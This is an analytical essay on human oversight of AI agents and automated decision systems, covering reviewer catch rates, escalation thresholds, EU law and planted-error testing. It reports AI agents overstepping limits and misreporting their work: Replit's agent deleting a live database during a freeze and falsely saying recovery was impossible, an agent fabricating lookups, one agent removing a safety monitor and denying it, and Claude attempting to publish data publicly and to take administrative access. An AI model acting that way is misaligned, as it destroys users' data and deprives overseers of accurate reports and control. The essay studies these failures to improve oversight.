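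Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the software did not enforce it. The agent therefore had full autonomy over the command that deleted the data, although Lemkin thought he had a human in the loop.

A reviewer would have had to notice that the command would erase records in the live database, not a test copy, and that the freeze was still in force. Lemkin knew about the freeze and what the data was worth. He could have recognised the danger if a prompt had made clear which database the command would change, but he might have missed it if he had seen only a line of code.

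The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. A method for correcting a system's mistakes can fail when it is needed if it depends on the system's own account of what it did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. An agent working on a test copy then cannot delete the live data, even if no one reviews the command.

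### Mistakes that later steps build on

Agents also carry out long tasks in which one step depends on another. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2 percent chance of a mistake, about a third of the tasks will contain at least one. When no one reviews the intermediate steps, the agent may treat a mistake as a fact and base later steps on it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier point in its work would not have changed the account's name back.

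The researchers then examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents worked together, looking for the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The mistake typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67 percent of the run. In between, the agents typically reused the mistake about five times.

A person who checks only the finished work sees the mistake after much of the work depends on it. Checking the plan would come early enough to catch some of these mistakes. In 37 of the 95 runs, the mistake occurred while the system was setting up the task or deciding what to do. In another 34, it occurred while an agent was carrying out a step, when a reviewer might already have approved a sound plan.

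The evidence needed to catch the mistake was often available. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against it before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 19, an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. These figures don't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general, because the study covered only failures and left out runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered.

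Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have addressed each mistake. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had not used could have done so in 74 percent of runs, a clear statement of the task and its limits at the start in 67 percent, a check of the agents' beliefs against the actual files or web pages in 43 percent, and human review in 33 percent. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated the mistake after going back.

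These percentages are rough. An AI model made the judgments, and no person checked a sample of them, although the model placed the first mistake within one step of an existing human label in 59 percent of the runs that allowed a comparison. Nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. None of the runs had a human overseer, so the 33 percent only estimates where a person could have helped, and a real reviewer would miss some of those mistakes.

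The runs also took place in closed test environments, and none changed a shared or outside system. The study therefore provides little evidence about the damage errors do outside an agent's work, though it is good evidence that they can spread within it.

### What monitoring, undo and gradual rollout can restore

In many settings, an organisation can correct mistakes without reviewing every decision. It can monitor results, make actions reversible, and limit how much the system does until it has a good record. This may work better than asking tired reviewers to approve thousands of cases.

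The table applies some of these measures to the benefits agency. The monthly audits cover a random 5 percent of cases.

| Arrangement | Days until ten errors are confirmed | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every case, catching 29% | 3.5 | 34, of which 10 stopped |
| Audit in which staff phone each person and catch 80% | 30 | 300 |
| Appeals by 5%, with rulings after 60 days | 80 | 800 |
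| Audit in which staff read only the file and catch 29% | 90 | 900 |
| The same appeals, but with a limit of 50 decisions a day | 260 | 260 |

The audit with phone calls takes 750 calls a month, compared with 15,000 reviews, and reveals the pattern within the first month. The audit that covers only the file reveals it later than appeals would. Limiting the system to 50 decisions a day makes the pattern take much longer to appear but reduces the number of people harmed from 800 to 260.

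A waiting period can restore some of the chance to stop a decision in time. For instance, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that an agency not collect a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection to continue. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, publication of those rulings, and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The recommendation for that body does not include a power to halt a system. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

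These measures work well for some gaps and poorly for others. Known gaps are the easiest to handle because the system can escalate the case. Unknown gaps are manageable if the error soon becomes obvious and is easy to reverse. When a bank's software wrongly blocks a card, the customer usually finds out at the till and phones the bank, which can unblock it in minutes. Having someone approve each block beforehand would add little and delay correct blocks.

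Gradual rollout is weaker protection against rare gaps. Assuming one renewal per patient, a gap that affects one case in 1,000 has a 22 percent chance of appearing among the 250 patients in Utah's first phase. The chance rises to 71 percent after the next 1,000 patients. Even then, someone has to recognise the case when it occurs.

Monitoring can also miss an error because the people doing it share the system's assumptions. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt's rules and concluded that the debts were accurate given the information available. The fault was treating that information as sufficient. An audit that only checks whether a system follows its own rules cannot find a missing rule or a mistaken idea of what the decision is for. To find these problems, auditors need to check decisions independently of the system, for example by getting payslips from a sample of people and calculating their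 benefits from scratch.

The hardest gaps to cover are those whose effects are permanent and go unreported. If a patient doesn't mention an ulcer and it later bleeds, the hospital may have no reason to tell Doctronic. How much is lost under full autonomy depends on whether the reviewing physician would have phoned the patient or only read the history the system had collected.

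## How an AI model should act when no one will check its work

A decision that is reasonable for an AI model to offer as advice can be reckless for it to carry out without review. Suppose a model decides to renew a prescription based on a patient's record, but the record leaves out an ulcer. If the model suggests the renewal to a physician, the physician still has a chance to stop it, but if the model sends it straight to the pharmacy, the renewal goes through.

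A model that advises a physician can also state its assumptions. A physician who reads "Renew, provided the patient has had no stomach trouble since the last visit" knows what to ask. Writing the same sentence in a log that nobody reads doesn't protect the patient, so a model that acts alone has to act differently when it is in doubt, for example by asking the patient or holding the renewal.

The reviewer's catch rate, q, determines how much more risk a model can take when it only advises. If an error has probability p and causes a loss L, the expected loss is pL when the model acts alone and p(1 − q)L when a reviewer sees the proposal first. With a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors, the model could be wrong ten times as often for the same expected loss. With one who catches 29 percent, as in the cost model, it could be wrong only 1.4 times as often. A reviewer may therefore miss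 most of the mistakes a model makes when it guesses freely because a person will check.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task. It asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as asking someone a question while continuing with other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also asks for special caution before destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when a model works alone. A pause is most likely to be worth the time it takes just before such an action.

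*Executing Actions with Care*, an unofficial copy of Claude Code's instructions, allows the agent to freely edit files and run tests on the user's computer. Before an action that is hard to reverse or that affects a shared system, the agent should describe the action and ask for confirmation, unless the user has told it to work more independently. The stated reason is that "the cost of pausing to confirm is low", while the harm from lost work or a deleted branch can be great.

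OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new Spec, which calls the model GPT, the model should ask for clarification when it needs to, or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection.

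The Spec limits how GPT may act on a guess about what a user will decide. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An agent working overnight can't ask a sleeping user. If it applies the same principle, it should not delete files just because the user would probably agree. It can move them to a folder where the user can find them, or leave them alone until morning.

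Both companies let users reduce interruptions. OpenAI now lets users explicitly override its principle on controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise such effects. A user who overrides a default like this accepts more risk, perhaps without knowing which actions the agent will later consider.

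Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on how models should handle uncertainty. Anthropic wants Claude's stated confidence to match the evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about. The companies differ more in approach. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what GPT should do in difficult cases.

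These documents describe how models are meant to behave, but the models sometimes behave differently. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how the company supplements the model's judgment in dots, its always-on personal agents, with rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

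### When a question is worth its cost

Instructions such as "be careful" and "ask when unsure" don't specify how unsure a model has to be. Statisticians were studying this question long before AI agents existed. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed machines that read printed characters and can refuse to classify unclear ones, an ability known as the reject option. If every refusal has a fixed cost, the machine should refuse when its chance of error exceeds the cost of refusing divided by the cost of an error.

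Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal, whoever handles the case afterwards. Later research on learning to defer, including work by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2018, also accounts for human mistakes. A system should hand over the cases that the available person is likely to handle better, which may not be the cases that are hardest for it.

For a model deciding whether to ask a reviewer, the two ideas combine into a simple rule. If c is the cost of asking, the model should ask when:

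pqL > c

The left side is the loss that asking is expected to prevent. If an error costs $5,000, a question costs $10 and the reviewer catches every error, the model should ask whenever its chance of error is above 0.2 percent. If the reviewer catches only 29 percent of errors, the threshold rises to about 0.7 percent. The table shows the threshold in some other situations, all with invented figures.

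| Situation | Loss from an error | Cost of asking | Catch rate | Ask above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | $5,000 | $10 | 100% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer who misses most errors | $5,000 | $10 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Same reviewer, but a more specific question | $5,000 | $10 | 80% | 0.25% |
| Same reviewer, but the agent must wait overnight | $5,000 | $200 | 29% | 14% |
| Same reviewer, but the error is cheap to undo | $50 | $10 | 29% | 69% |

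The third row is the easiest to bring about. For the old branches, the agent could ask, "Do you want me to delete these branches for the whole team, or only on your computer?" This question raises the catch rate by drawing attention to the one fact that matters, so it is worth asking even when the agent has less doubt.

The last row shows how much reversibility matters. An agent that backs up a file before changing it reduces the possible loss from $5,000 to $50 and can usually continue without asking, but only if the backup works. Anyone who sets L at $50 because an undo button exists, without testing it, may underestimate the loss by a factor of 100.

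The rule doesn't account for people wrongly overriding the system. Including these errors, using the cost model's figures, raises the threshold in the second row from 0.7 to about 1 percent. Asking a patient a factual question carries less of this risk than asking for approval, because the patient supplies information and the system still makes the decision.

When nobody can answer in time, q is zero and asking is pointless. The model must then either act or leave the step undone, and leaving it undone can also do harm, for instance if a patient runs out of a blood thinner. Whoever deploys the system should therefore decide in advance what it does when nobody replies, and the decision may be different for renewing a drug than for deleting a file.

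### Errors the model does not expect

The rule uses the model's own estimate of its chance of error. Suppose a model estimates that chance at 0.1 percent for every case, but the true figure is 2 percent. The estimate is below the threshold for asking even a perfect reviewer, so the model never asks for review. In 10,000 cases it makes 200 errors that cost $1 million in total, the same loss as in the cost model with no reviewer. Asking a perfect reviewer about every case would have saved $90 a case, and asking the reviewer who catches 29 percent of errors would have saved $19.

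The owners can catch a mistake like this by comparing the model's estimates with the results. If staff looked beyond the record in 500 random cases that the model had given a 0.1 percent chance of error, they would probably find about ten errors instead of one or none. The owners could then correct the estimates or lower the threshold.

A harder problem remains even when the model's estimate is correct. If 10,000 patients have identical records and ten of them have an ulcer they did not mention, the chance of error based on the record is 0.1 percent for each patient, and a model that gives this estimate is perfectly calibrated. It should not ask a reviewer about any of them, because 10,000 questions would cost $100,000 and prevent at most $50,000 of harm, but ten patients will still receive the wrong drug. Escalation only addresses gaps the model can detect. Better calibration does not change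 that, but adding a question about ulcers to the intake form might.

Agents also miss warnings in their own input. In the study of 95 failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues found 41 in which an agent's input contained evidence against the mistake but no agent mentioned it. In 25 runs, the original fault was a fabrication, such as an agent reporting a lookup it had never performed. If an agent invents a fact and then treats it as established, it won't report any doubt about it.

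Stating a doubt did not help much either. In 14 runs where nobody detected the fault, an agent expressed uncertainty, for instance by writing "please verify", but no other agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually tried again or changed the next step while keeping the false belief. None of the 34 responses fully removed the original mistake. Although these were all failed runs, they suggest that a request for verification needs a recipient who must answer before the agent can continue.

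### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Two models can make the same number of errors but differ in how well they identify them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. Given an agent, a set of cases and several possible oversight rules, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) finds the cheapest rule that reaches a required level of reliability, then tests it on new cases.

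The researchers, most of whom work for Scale AI, applied READY to 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records. One question asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the time of the scan and the patient's earlier level of creatinine (a substance that builds up when the kidneys fail), compare that level with later results, and apply the clinical standard. It then gave a verdict and its confidence, and under the oversight rule the verdict was either accepted or sent to a clinician.

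Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Over 10,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews, which would cost an extra $9,600 at $10 each.

Suppose, for example, that two systems are each wrong in 27 of 100 cases, so a benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank them equally. A person then reviews each system's 40 least confident answers. If the first system is least confident in exactly the cases it gets wrong, those 40 answers will include all 27 errors. If the second system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, its 40 answers will include about 11.

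The percentages depend on more than the agents' confidence, however. If reviewers corrected every error, sending them 12 or 13 percent of cases at random would bring either system to 76 percent. READY also requires statistical support on the new cases, which calls for a margin above the target, and reviewers' mistakes would require still more review. The target is low, since about one verdict in four could still be wrong. A hospital would want a much higher target for real medical decisions, and might find that no rule reaches it.

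In this test, the confidence score came at the end of each run, so the researchers could try different thresholds on the same saved runs. They couldn't do this for an agent that asks a question halfway through a task, because the answer changes what it does next. Chatrath and colleagues note that researchers must run or simulate such cases again under each rule, so finding a good policy for questions during a task takes more work.

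### How often agents ask and users interrupt

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports data on ordinary use of Claude Code from before automated checks became its default. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns (a turn is the work an agent does after one message from the user), and experienced users in about 9 percent. But experienced users also let the agent act without step-by-step approval in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share among new users.

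Experienced users seem to have stopped approving every action and instead supervise the agent, stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments or whether the agent asked useful questions. An agent could ask often about minor choices, such as the colour of a button, and still delete a database without asking.

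In newer figures from Anthropic, a separate check blocked at least one action that an agent had tried to take in about 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since the middle of May 2026. Some of those blocks may have been unnecessary, so the figure does not measure how often agents behave dangerously.

Anthropic also describes three actions that the check blocked inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have interrupted model training on hundreds of processors.

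Anthropic chose these examples to show its check working, so they aren't evidence of how often such things happen. A rule based on the agent's own doubt might not have prevented the upload, because Claude apparently regarded the public site as a reasonable substitute for the internal drive. A separate check with a rule about where company data may go could stop the upload even if Claude had no doubts.

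### The cost of asking too often

A single question may be little trouble to answer, as the Claude Code instructions assume, but approval fatigue makes later ones less useful. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If a mistake would lose $5,000 and a question costs $10, that drop raises the probability of a mistake needed to justify asking from 1.2 percent to 4 percent. An agent that asks about trivial matters early in a session may therefore make its reviewer less likely to catch a mistake when it later asks about something important.

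Users can also turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point done so or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. Gusto adopted the automated check because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permissions entirely. If a user turns off all prompts because there are too many, no prompt will catch the next dangerous command.

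Waiting also delays useful work. Among business customers that adopted the automated check, people who used it completed about 25 percent more sets of code changes. Early adopters may already have been more productive, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more value. But an agent that stops at midnight to wait for an answer it didn't need may waste the whole night.

An agent can interrupt the user less often by collecting minor questions and asking them together at a natural break, while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answers. It should ask about an irreversible step, such as deleting data, right away and before taking the step, because the data could otherwise be gone by the time the user reads the question.

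### Whether a model can tell that someone will review

The escalation rule requires the model to determine whether a person will see its work, which is often impossible from the conversation alone. A user may read the model's answer carefully or may have connected the model to a program that carries out every answer automatically. People can also be mistaken about this, as Jason Lemkin was with Replit's agent.

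The two companies' guidance addresses part of this objection. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. OpenAI tells GPT to "treat the side effects of its actions as real", even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that this should cover all effects, since an action's direct result matters at least as much as its side effects. The default is sound because a model that mistakes a real database for a test may destroy it, whereas treating a test as real wastes only a little effort.

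A model should be just as honest and respect the same limits whether or not anyone is watching. It does have a reason to offer a tentative answer when a reviewer can stop an action before it takes effect. But if it wrongly assumes such a reviewer exists, it will risk errors that nobody will catch.

The safer default is to assume that no one will review an action unless the software requires a review. This assumption does little harm when reviewers catch few errors. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a person will see the action first, and that this person catches 29 percent of errors. About 77 percent of the expected loss remains, so assuming no review overestimates the loss by only about 30 percent. If the person catches 90 percent of errors, the same assumption overstates the loss by a factor of 3.6, and the model will hold back or request guidance far too often.

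The people who deploy a model can remove most of this guesswork by telling it who will see its output, whether they will see it before it takes effect, and whether they can undo it. In the Utah pilot, for example, Doctronic could tell the system when physicians stop reading every renewal before it takes effect.

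## How to design a review that catches what the system misses

The organisation that deploys a system decides who reviews its decisions, how long reviewers have and what they can see. In the European Union, two laws limit those choices. The AI Act requires companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions.

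### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including AI that screens job applicants, scores credit or assesses benefit claims. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as relying automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

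Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

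The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The organisation must suspend the system if it has reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time per case. A provider might decide that a warning in the manual is enough to make overseers aware of automation bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the experiments that instructions cannot prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A European technical standard covering human oversight may eventually supply more detail, but it was still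 under development in December 2025, according to Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. This gives people a form of appeal, but it doesn't require anyone to review the decision before it takes effect.

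An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. DataIQ's *Industry vows to fight GDPR clampdown on data profiling* reported that, under European regulators' draft of the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), human oversight had to be meaningful and not token. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people but leaves the lending decision to banks. The court held that the score itself can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on a German court's description, in which a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

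An office whose reviewers nearly always follow the system may be making automated decisions, even if it describes them as human ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that organisations presume this when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers had the final say on whether to hold a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. However, good reviewers will also agree with an accurate system nearly every time. To tell them from people who approve everything, an organisation has to check what each does when the system is wrong.

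The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the changes appeared to be missing from an early draft by the Council, which represents member states. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council agreed its position on the wider reform in October 2026, before the Parliament had settled its own, so the existing article remains in force. Britain has already replaced its version. The new text, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

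### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rested on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

Green's first premise is that the evidence shows people can't oversee algorithms effectively. Much of the research on automation bias supports this, as does the bail court where 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. But Allegheny's call workers resisted many wrong risk scores, and a few of the bail judges improved on the algorithm. The evidence better supports a weaker premise, that people often fail at oversight unless the conditions are right. If so, a law could help by requiring those conditions.

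The second premise is that a safeguard that doesn't work makes a faulty system easier to adopt, because officials and the public believe someone is catching its mistakes. Utah offered this kind of reassurance when it told its medical board that a physician was reviewing every refill. That would be a good answer if there were evidence that the physicians caught most wrong renewals. But officials don't always need such reassurance, since Michigan and Australia adopted faulty systems that left people out of most decisions. Nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human review, so the effect of that promise can't be measured.

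Green also argues that oversight requirements let vendors and agencies escape blame because a reviewer approved the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. One reply is that the law can hold the organisation responsible for its reviewers' competence, authority and support, as Article 26 does in part.

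Green concludes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. An agency can get a fair idea of how well reviewers will do by testing them on past cases whose correct answers are known, before the system decides anything. A serious objection to Green's proposal is that rejecting the algorithm may leave decisions to people who make worse ones. In the bail court, refusing to use the algorithm because judges override it badly would have left the whole decision to the same judges.

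### Six conditions that someone can check

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In the first, a person takes over when the system fails. In the second, the person detects and corrects the system's errors. In the third, the person does this while leaving correct decisions unchanged, so that person and system together outperform either one. The third includes the argument's fifth premise, that corrections outweigh wrong overrides.

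They also group the causes of success into human, technical and organisational factors. The conditions below follow that grouping, and each has an indicator an organisation could track.

| Condition | What it means | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer could decide the case alone | Share of test cases decided correctly without the system's output |
| Time | The reviewer can look for evidence | Minutes allowed per case, compared with the time reviewers take when they catch an error |
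| Information | The reviewer can learn facts the system lacks | Share of reviews that used a source unavailable to the system |
| Authority | The reviewer can change the decision | Share of attempted corrections that took effect before the decision did |
| Independence | The reviewer's blind spots differ from the system's | Miss rate on the system's own errors, divided by miss rate on planted errors |
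| Vigilance | The reviewer keeps checking | Catch rate on planted errors, early and late in a shift |

Managers often make several of these decisions at once without meaning to. In one US state that checked food-benefit cases before payment, experienced caseworkers needed just under 5 minutes to check a household's income and about 7.5 minutes to check more of the case. A manager who allows 5 minutes per case therefore also keeps reviewers from checking much besides income, however competent they are.

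Independence is the hardest condition to measure. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a method for AI models that write and test software, and it works equally well for a person reviewing a system. Let b be the chance that the system gets a particular case wrong, and t the chance that the reviewer would miss an error in that case. The share of all cases in which an error gets past both is:

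P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average over all cases. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the system and the reviewer tend to do badly on the same cases. Multiplying the two average rates gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are difficult. The system is wrong in 11 of those and in 9 of the 900 ordinary ones. The reviewer misses 90 percent of errors in difficult cases and 30 percent in ordinary ones, so almost 13 of the 20 errors get through. Using the reviewer's average miss rate over all 1,000 cases, 36 percent, would give an estimate of only about 7. That estimate is too low because more than half of the system's errors are in the cases the reviewer also finds hard.

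Ghanem's ratio divides the share of the system's own errors that the reviewer misses by the share of randomly planted errors that the reviewer would miss. Here those shares are 63 percent and 36 percent, so the ratio is 1.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer and the system fail independently. To calculate the ratio, an organisation needs some cases in which someone else has established that the system was wrong, for instance by interviewing the people concerned.

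### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers planted one dangerous command in each session. An organisation can similarly test its reviewers during daily work by inserting wrong decisions among real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airport security software does this when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Planted errors test the third and fourth premises, that reviewers notice a problem and act on it. They may also make reviewers better at noticing problems, since someone who comes across an error every few days has a reason to keep looking. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed could help further, as feedback may have done in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of silent coding errors.

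Suppose a benefits agency plants 50 errors over several months and its reviewers catch 20. The catch rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 28 to 54 percent by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. The reviewers therefore probably miss between 46 and 72 percent of errors like these. If the agency had promised the public that review catches most mistakes, this result would give the promise little support.

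It can also conclude that the review is probably worth its cost. In the earlier cost model, with 10,000 cases and 200 harmful gaps, review broke even at a catch rate of about 15 percent. If reviewers catch real gaps as often as planted ones, review would save roughly $130,000 at a catch rate of 28 percent and about $390,000 at 54 percent.

The result is weak evidence about individual reviewers. If five people each saw ten planted errors, one might have caught two and another six. Two equally good reviewers would differ by four or more by chance about one time in nine. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points on either side would take about 370 planted errors.

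The agency can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors reviewers missed. If they stopped 12 real errors in the same period, a 40 percent catch rate implies about 30 in total, of which 18 got through. Based on the ends of the interval, between 10 and 31 could have got through, before allowing for chance in the 12.

All of this depends on the planted errors resembling real ones. If the reviewers miss 60 percent of planted errors but Ghanem's ratio is 1.5, they miss 90 percent of the system's own. The 12 errors they stopped would then be a tenth of the total, and another 108 would have gotten through. People who write planted errors will choose mistakes they can think of, which leaves out the unknown gaps that the designers have not anticipated. Past errors that came to light through appeals or interviews make better test cases.

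A 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA had the same limit. Ghanem reports that automated systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86 percent) that the organisers had planted in software, along with 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. Nobody knows how many other real flaws the software contained, so the 86 percent is a catch rate only for the planted ones.

Reviewing 50 planted errors at $10 each costs only $500, plus an expert's time to write them, but planting errors also carries larger risks. Software must cancel every planted decision before it takes effect, whatever the reviewer does. Reviewers who expect traps may start rejecting good decisions, so the agency should also include cases it knows to be correct and count how often reviewers override them. When real errors are very rare, planting enough to measure the catch rate will probably make reviewers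 more alert than usual. Adding 50 errors to a workload with 10 real ones, for example, makes errors six times as common.

### Getting a judgment that does not depend on the system

People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, which Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring bias. Hiding the system's decision until reviewers record their own addresses the third premise, because they have to examine the case to reach a decision. Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind reduced reliance on wrong answers.

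Having reviewers judge a case first protects less if they can change their answer after seeing the system's. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, radiographers and students judged each X-ray before seeing the AI's output, and wrong output still made them less accurate. It is better to keep the first judgment and send any disagreement to another person, who sees both answers without knowing which came from the system.

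Deciding a case unaided takes longer than an ordinary review because the reviewer has to do the whole job. If an unaided decision takes 15 minutes and an ordinary review takes 3, deciding 10,000 cases unaided adds 2,000 hours of work. Doing this for a random sample of 500 adds 100 hours, and the agency can still estimate how often an independent expert would have decided differently.

A reviewer who judges independently but from the same incomplete file will repeat the system's mistake, as Michigan's investigators did with averaged wages. The second premise is that the reviewer has the missing knowledge or can get it. To meet it, reviewers need a source of information that the system doesn't use, such as a phone call to the patient or payslips from the employer. Allegheny's workers could use what callers told them, and they often disregarded scores that were wrong. This measure perhaps has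 the best evidence behind it, but it is also among the most time-consuming, because reviewers have to reach other people, who may take days to answer.

Organisations sometimes add a second AI model instead. Ghanem warns that two companies' models may have learned from much the same data, so a reviewer from a different vendor isn't necessarily independent. A program that applies fixed rules can provide an independent check for the errors those rules cover. Neither can settle whether the instructions were right, a question Ghanem reserves for people. In the dispute over Utah's refills, for example, a second model given the same instructions would probably also treat a refill as an administrative task.

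### Choosing which cases people see

Reviewers are most useful in cases where their knowledge could change the action, a potential that Shah and colleagues call boundary regret. Many agencies instead rank cases by the risk of an error. Reviewers can use that ranking to choose which file to open, but not to decide where to look in it.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares reviewing cases by risk score alone with also using a language model to flag particular discrepancies in each case file, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. SNAP is the US food-benefit programme, and from October 2027 states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The study simulated the language model and found that, under its main assumptions, reviewing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as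 combining risk scores with AI flags.

The study used errors that auditors had recorded and assumed, without testing an AI system, that AI would flag 80 percent of the detectable ones and that 80 percent of its flags would be right. It also assumed that a reviewer needs 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects 80 percent of the real errors flagged, but needs 10 minutes to search one part of a case without a flag and succeeds only half the time. On those figures, an hour spent checking flags corrects about 7.7 errors. An hour spent searching without flags would succeed in only three of the six parts searched, even if all six contained an error. Much of the advantage of checking flags therefore follows from the assumptions, although it persisted when the study varied them over a wide range.

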